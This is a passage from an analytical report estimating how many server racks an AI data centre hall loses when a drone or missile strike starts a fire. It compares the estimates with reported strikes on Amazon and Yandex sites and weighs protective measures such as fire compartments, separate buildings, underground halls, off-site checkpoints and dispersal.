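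The fire walls also have to survive the strike. Damage with a 30-metre radius reaches one of the two walls from 40 per cent of possible positions, and damage with a 15-metre radius does so from 20 per cent. Even if fire always spread into a second compartment in these cases, the walls would prevent more damage at the 30-metre radius than reducing the radius to 15 metres would, once f exceeded about 12 per cent.

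### From a damaged building to stopped servers

The next part of the estimate counts racks instead of square metres. Each rack counts once, at the first step on this list that applies to it:

- **Destroyed:** the explosion, a falling roof or fire has ruined the rack.
- **Exposed to smoke or water:** the rack may work again, but only after cleaning and testing.
- **Without power or cooling:** the rack is clean and intact, but something it depends on has failed.
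- **Shut down for safety:** the rack could run, but the fire service has cut the power or engineers have not yet cleared the building.

The low case has a 15-metre radius and a small fire that crews put out. Even a small fire can spread smoke and water, so the estimate assumes that 24 racks get wet or smoky, the rest of their block loses power or cooling, and the other block in the compartment shuts down for inspection. The central case has a 30-metre radius and a fire that destroys one compartment. Smoke or water affects another 80 racks, 80 more lose power or cooling because their pipes or cables ran through the fire, and operators shut down the rest of the hall for safety. In the high case, the explosion breaks a fire wall, two compartments burn, and smoke fills the last one.

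| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor with serious structural or fire damage | 2.4% | 33% | 67% |
| Racks destroyed | 11 | 160 | 320 |
| Racks exposed to smoke or water | 24 | 80 | 160 |
| Other racks without power or cooling | 45 | 80 | 0 |
| Other racks shut down for safety | 80 | 160 | 0 |
| Racks running on the first day | 320 | 0 | 0 |
| Racks running after safety checks | 400 | 160 | 0 |
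| Computing lost over the first year | 9% | 46% | 72% |

The numbers of racks that lose power or suffer smoke damage are estimates based on judgement, and an owner with real drawings should replace them with figures based on those drawings. Counting every rack in a burnt compartment as destroyed may overstate the loss, since the flames may not reach parts of the hall with little fuel.

The last row also depends on assumed repair times of two weeks for safety checks, two months for cleaning, six months for power and cooling, and a year for new racks. The six-month figure is within the range of delivery times Linesight published for cooling equipment. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) also cites a Russian newspaper report that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive.

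In the low case, more than half of the year's loss comes from the 45 intact racks without power or cooling. If hired chillers and generators got them running again after one month instead of six, the year's loss would fall from 9 to 5 per cent. The high-case estimate of 72 per cent is probably too low, because the surviving compartment would be next to a demolition site and might not reopen within two months.

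### Comparison with the recorded strikes

At Amazon's best-documented site, the number of racks knocked offline was close to the low case. An internal document described "major structural damage" and 19 racks offline, according to a Business Insider article reposted as JBizNews' *Amazon says 3 data centers were damaged by drone strikes*. The low case has 11 racks destroyed and 35 either destroyed or exposed. However, the document does not say how many racks the site had, and an offline rack may still be repairable.

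The low case assumes that two thirds of the racks keep running on the first day, which looks optimistic compared with what happened at two Amazon sites. At the first site, air-handling units stopped when the power failed, and some also broke down mechanically. The second shut down after an "indirect impact" and a small fire, and nobody could enter without government approval.

Two of the three Yandex sites, Sasovo and Vladimir, also stopped completely, while Kaluga lost "several modules" (Meduza, 2026, *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers*). Yandex said in a notice that Vladimir "has shut down completely" (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). At Sasovo, about a third of the building was damaged and all operations stopped, as the central case assumes. The match is partly luck, since the number of hits and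 the layout inside are unknown.

The central case may exaggerate the number of ruined racks, judging by Yandex's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) concluded that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three, and four specialists interviewed for it were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Eleven days later, Yandex said that the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). They were still offline. If Yandex's statement is accurate, they belong in the last two steps of the estimate, not the first two.

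The low case's first-day figure does not fit Amazon's sites, but if it were set to zero it would no longer fit Kaluga. The press is also more likely to report serious damage. The low case is better read as what a well-divided site might achieve. In all three cases, an owner whose fire service would have to cut power to the whole building should plan for no racks running on the first day.

### How an AI hall differs from a warehouse

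An AI hall holds less fuel than a full warehouse, so a fire should usually spread more slowly and give crews more time, but each square metre burned costs far more. At Epoch AI's estimate of $87,000 per square metre for Abilene, the hypothetical hall and its computers would be worth about $2.6 billion. By comparison, the medicine warehouse destroyed in Kyiv held goods worth up to about $3,400 per square metre, and medicines are expensive for warehouse stock.

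Most of the hall's value is in the racks. The property company JLL projects that land, power and buildings cost roughly $12 million per megawatt, according to Forbes reporter Liu. That comes to about $800 million for this hall and leaves $1.8 billion for the computers, or nearly $4 million per rack. This estimate combines figures from two sources, but the trade association AFCOM similarly describes modern AI racks as worth millions of dollars each. The destroyed racks would therefore cost about $40 million in the low case and about $600 million in the central case.

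Losing an AI rack also removes more computing capacity than losing an average rack. AFCOM's 2026 survey found an average of 27 kilowatts per rack, up from 16 the year before. A 140-kilowatt AI rack uses about five times that average, so losing ten of them removes as much capacity, measured by power, as losing about 50 average racks.

With liquid cooling, more racks lose cooling if the pumps fail, but fewer may be exposed to smoke. Specialists quoted by Meduza expected liquid-cooled parts to fare better in a fire. Yandex had begun to add liquid cooling through "sidecars", extra racks that transfer heat from the liquid to the room's air. Air must still carry that heat out of the building, so a site that uses outside air would still be partly exposed to soot.

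Server racks can take much longer to replace than warehouse shelving. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. Owners elsewhere do not face Russia's trade restrictions, but they still have to compete for chips. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. The assumption that new racks take a year could therefore be too short for some owners and too long for those with chips already on order.

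### Training jobs, checkpoints and copies

An AI training job is harder to divide than warehouse work. Thousands of chips each calculate part of an update to the model, exchange their results, then begin the next update together. If one chip stops responding, the others wait, and the job may have to restart without it.

Engineers usually arrange the chips in groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model. Suppose the 480 racks form 24 groups of 20. A group that loses one rack may have to stop until a spare replaces it. The 11 racks destroyed in the low case could therefore put 20 racks out of use if they all belonged to one group, or 220 if each belonged to a different group. Keeping each group within one power and cooling block makes the smaller loss more likely, and a few spare racks in other compartments would let damaged groups resume sooner.

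Serving a finished model to users is easier to protect because each group can answer requests on its own. Losing a third of the groups removes about a third of the capacity, and operators can send some users to other sites.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of what a training job needs to resume, including the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) and the records used to compute the next update. Common methods need about 14 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model takes about 14 terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can copy that to another site in about 19 minutes. With hourly checkpoints, a strike would erase about 50 minutes of training progress on average, counting the copying time, even if it destroyed every drive in the hall.

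A fire in the hall might destroy a checkpoint stored only there. Amazon's permanent data losses show why the second copy should be in another region. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* reports that the company advised customers to recover from "remote backups stored in other Regions". Engineers also need to copy the training data, software and settings, because the saved parameters may be hard to use without them.

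Even with copies of the work already done, continuing it requires working machines. If 160 racks pass the safety checks in the central case, a job with 60 days left would take at least 180 days on them, and a very large model might not fit on the remaining groups without changes. Resuming at full speed would require about 480 similar racks elsewhere. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still telling customers to move to other regions and had given no date for finishing repairs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

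### Protective choices compared

Protective measures change different steps of the estimate, so a measure that saves many racks in one case may save none in another. The table applies each measure separately to the central case.

| Measure | Main step it changes | Effect on the central case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six compartments instead of three | Racks destroyed | 80 destroyed instead of 160, if the walls hold | An explosion is more likely to reach a wall |
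| Three separate buildings on one campus | Smoke and safety shutdowns | Up to 320 racks keep running | More land and longer pipes and cables |
| Fully independent power and cooling | Racks without power or cooling | 240 racks run after safety checks instead of 160 | More equipment and space |
| Stronger roof | Radius of structural damage | No change if the compartment still burns | Much heavier frame and foundations |
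| Underground hall | Racks destroyed | Depends on depth and construction | Cost, access and smoke removal |
| Capacity at other sites | None in the hall | Work continues elsewhere | Extra computers, or other work has to stop |

Making compartments smaller does not reduce the burnt area proportionally. With six compartments, each 50 metres long, the average burnt area would fall from 14,000 to 10,000 square metres, instead of halving, if every fire wall within 30 metres of the explosion failed. Spending some of the money on stronger walls may therefore save more than adding another wall. Separate buildings avoid much of this problem if the gaps between them are wide enough to stop fire and most debris.

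Separate buildings can keep the surviving racks running, but they do not necessarily reduce the number destroyed. If one of three buildings burns out, its 160 racks are still lost. The other 320 can keep running on the first day if the buildings have separate power switches, smoke does not close the other two, and the fire service has agreed beforehand that cutting power to one building is enough.

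A light steel roof for this hall weighs about 450 tonnes, and a concrete roof 150 millimetres thick weighs about 10,800 tonnes. If the concrete reduced the radius from 30 to 15 metres, a strike without a large fire would destroy about 11 racks instead of about 45. The concrete would help more if it also kept out burning fuel and debris, which would lower f. But a heavy roof could make an explosion inside the hall worse.

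### Underground halls and dispersal

Several governments began to consider both hardening and dispersal in 2026. The United Arab Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, but Reuters reported in September that the project would probably become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to the report, officials were also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. Other likely changes included blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

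The account comes from six unnamed people, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval or what it would cost. Two sources expected the campus's first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, to continue with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Russia was also considering building data centers underground and camouflaging existing ones (Cawley, 2026, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*). Camouflage might reduce the chance of a hit, but it would not change any step in estimating the damage from one.

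Soil and rock can protect the racks in an underground hall from fragments and outside smoke, but the hall must still release the heat the racks produce. Dry coolers need so much outside air that some cooling equipment would remain above ground unless the site could release heat elsewhere, such as into a large body of water. A fire inside the hall may also be harder to fight because smoke and heat have fewer ways out.

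The best available cost figures come from Larry Hall of Survival Condo, which sells bunkers. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Hall says a new nuclear-hardened bunker in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building above ground. He expects construction to take over three years, compared with one and a half to three years for an ordinary data center. At that price, the hypothetical hall would cost about $650 million before power, cooling and servers, roughly $320 million more than the surface version. An existing bunker can be cheaper; Jones mentions one priced at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot, but it has only a sixth of this hall's floor area.

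The extra $320 million is about 12 per cent of the hall's total value, including its computers. Even if building underground prevented the entire central-case loss of $600 million in racks, the chance of such a strike over the hall's life would have to exceed 50 per cent for that saving alone to cover the extra cost. Counting lost business and building repairs would lower the threshold. Most owners far from a war would still struggle to justify the cost, but a government that cannot let a service stop may accept it.

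Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) also calls on governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure* (Stein, 2026) argues more broadly that cheap drones are turning concentrated infrastructure from a cost advantage into a security risk.

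The case for dispersing data is strong, because copying 14 terabytes costs very little compared with a $2.6 billion hall. It is weaker for computing capacity, because a second set of 480 racks would cost about $1.8 billion, over five times the extra cost of building the hall underground. Dispersal is much cheaper if the owner divides the same 480 racks among three sites, or uses the spare racks for work that can stop in an emergency. The owner still has to pay for more land, grid connections and staff.

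Distance also does not guarantee that the other sites survive. Fortune quotes Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data center matters little, but Amazon lost more than one. Yandex had six data centers, and Ukraine struck three of them within four days. Sites that share a grid connection or a network route can also fail together after a single strike.

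Large training jobs limit how far apart the racks can be. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a message and its reply take about 2 microseconds between buildings 200 metres apart and 1 millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart. Chips within one group exchange data too often to wait a millisecond each time. Separate groups can exchange results less often, so one job can span several sites if the links between them are fast enough. An owner who cannot afford such links can run a different job at each site and store copies of each site's checkpoints at the others.
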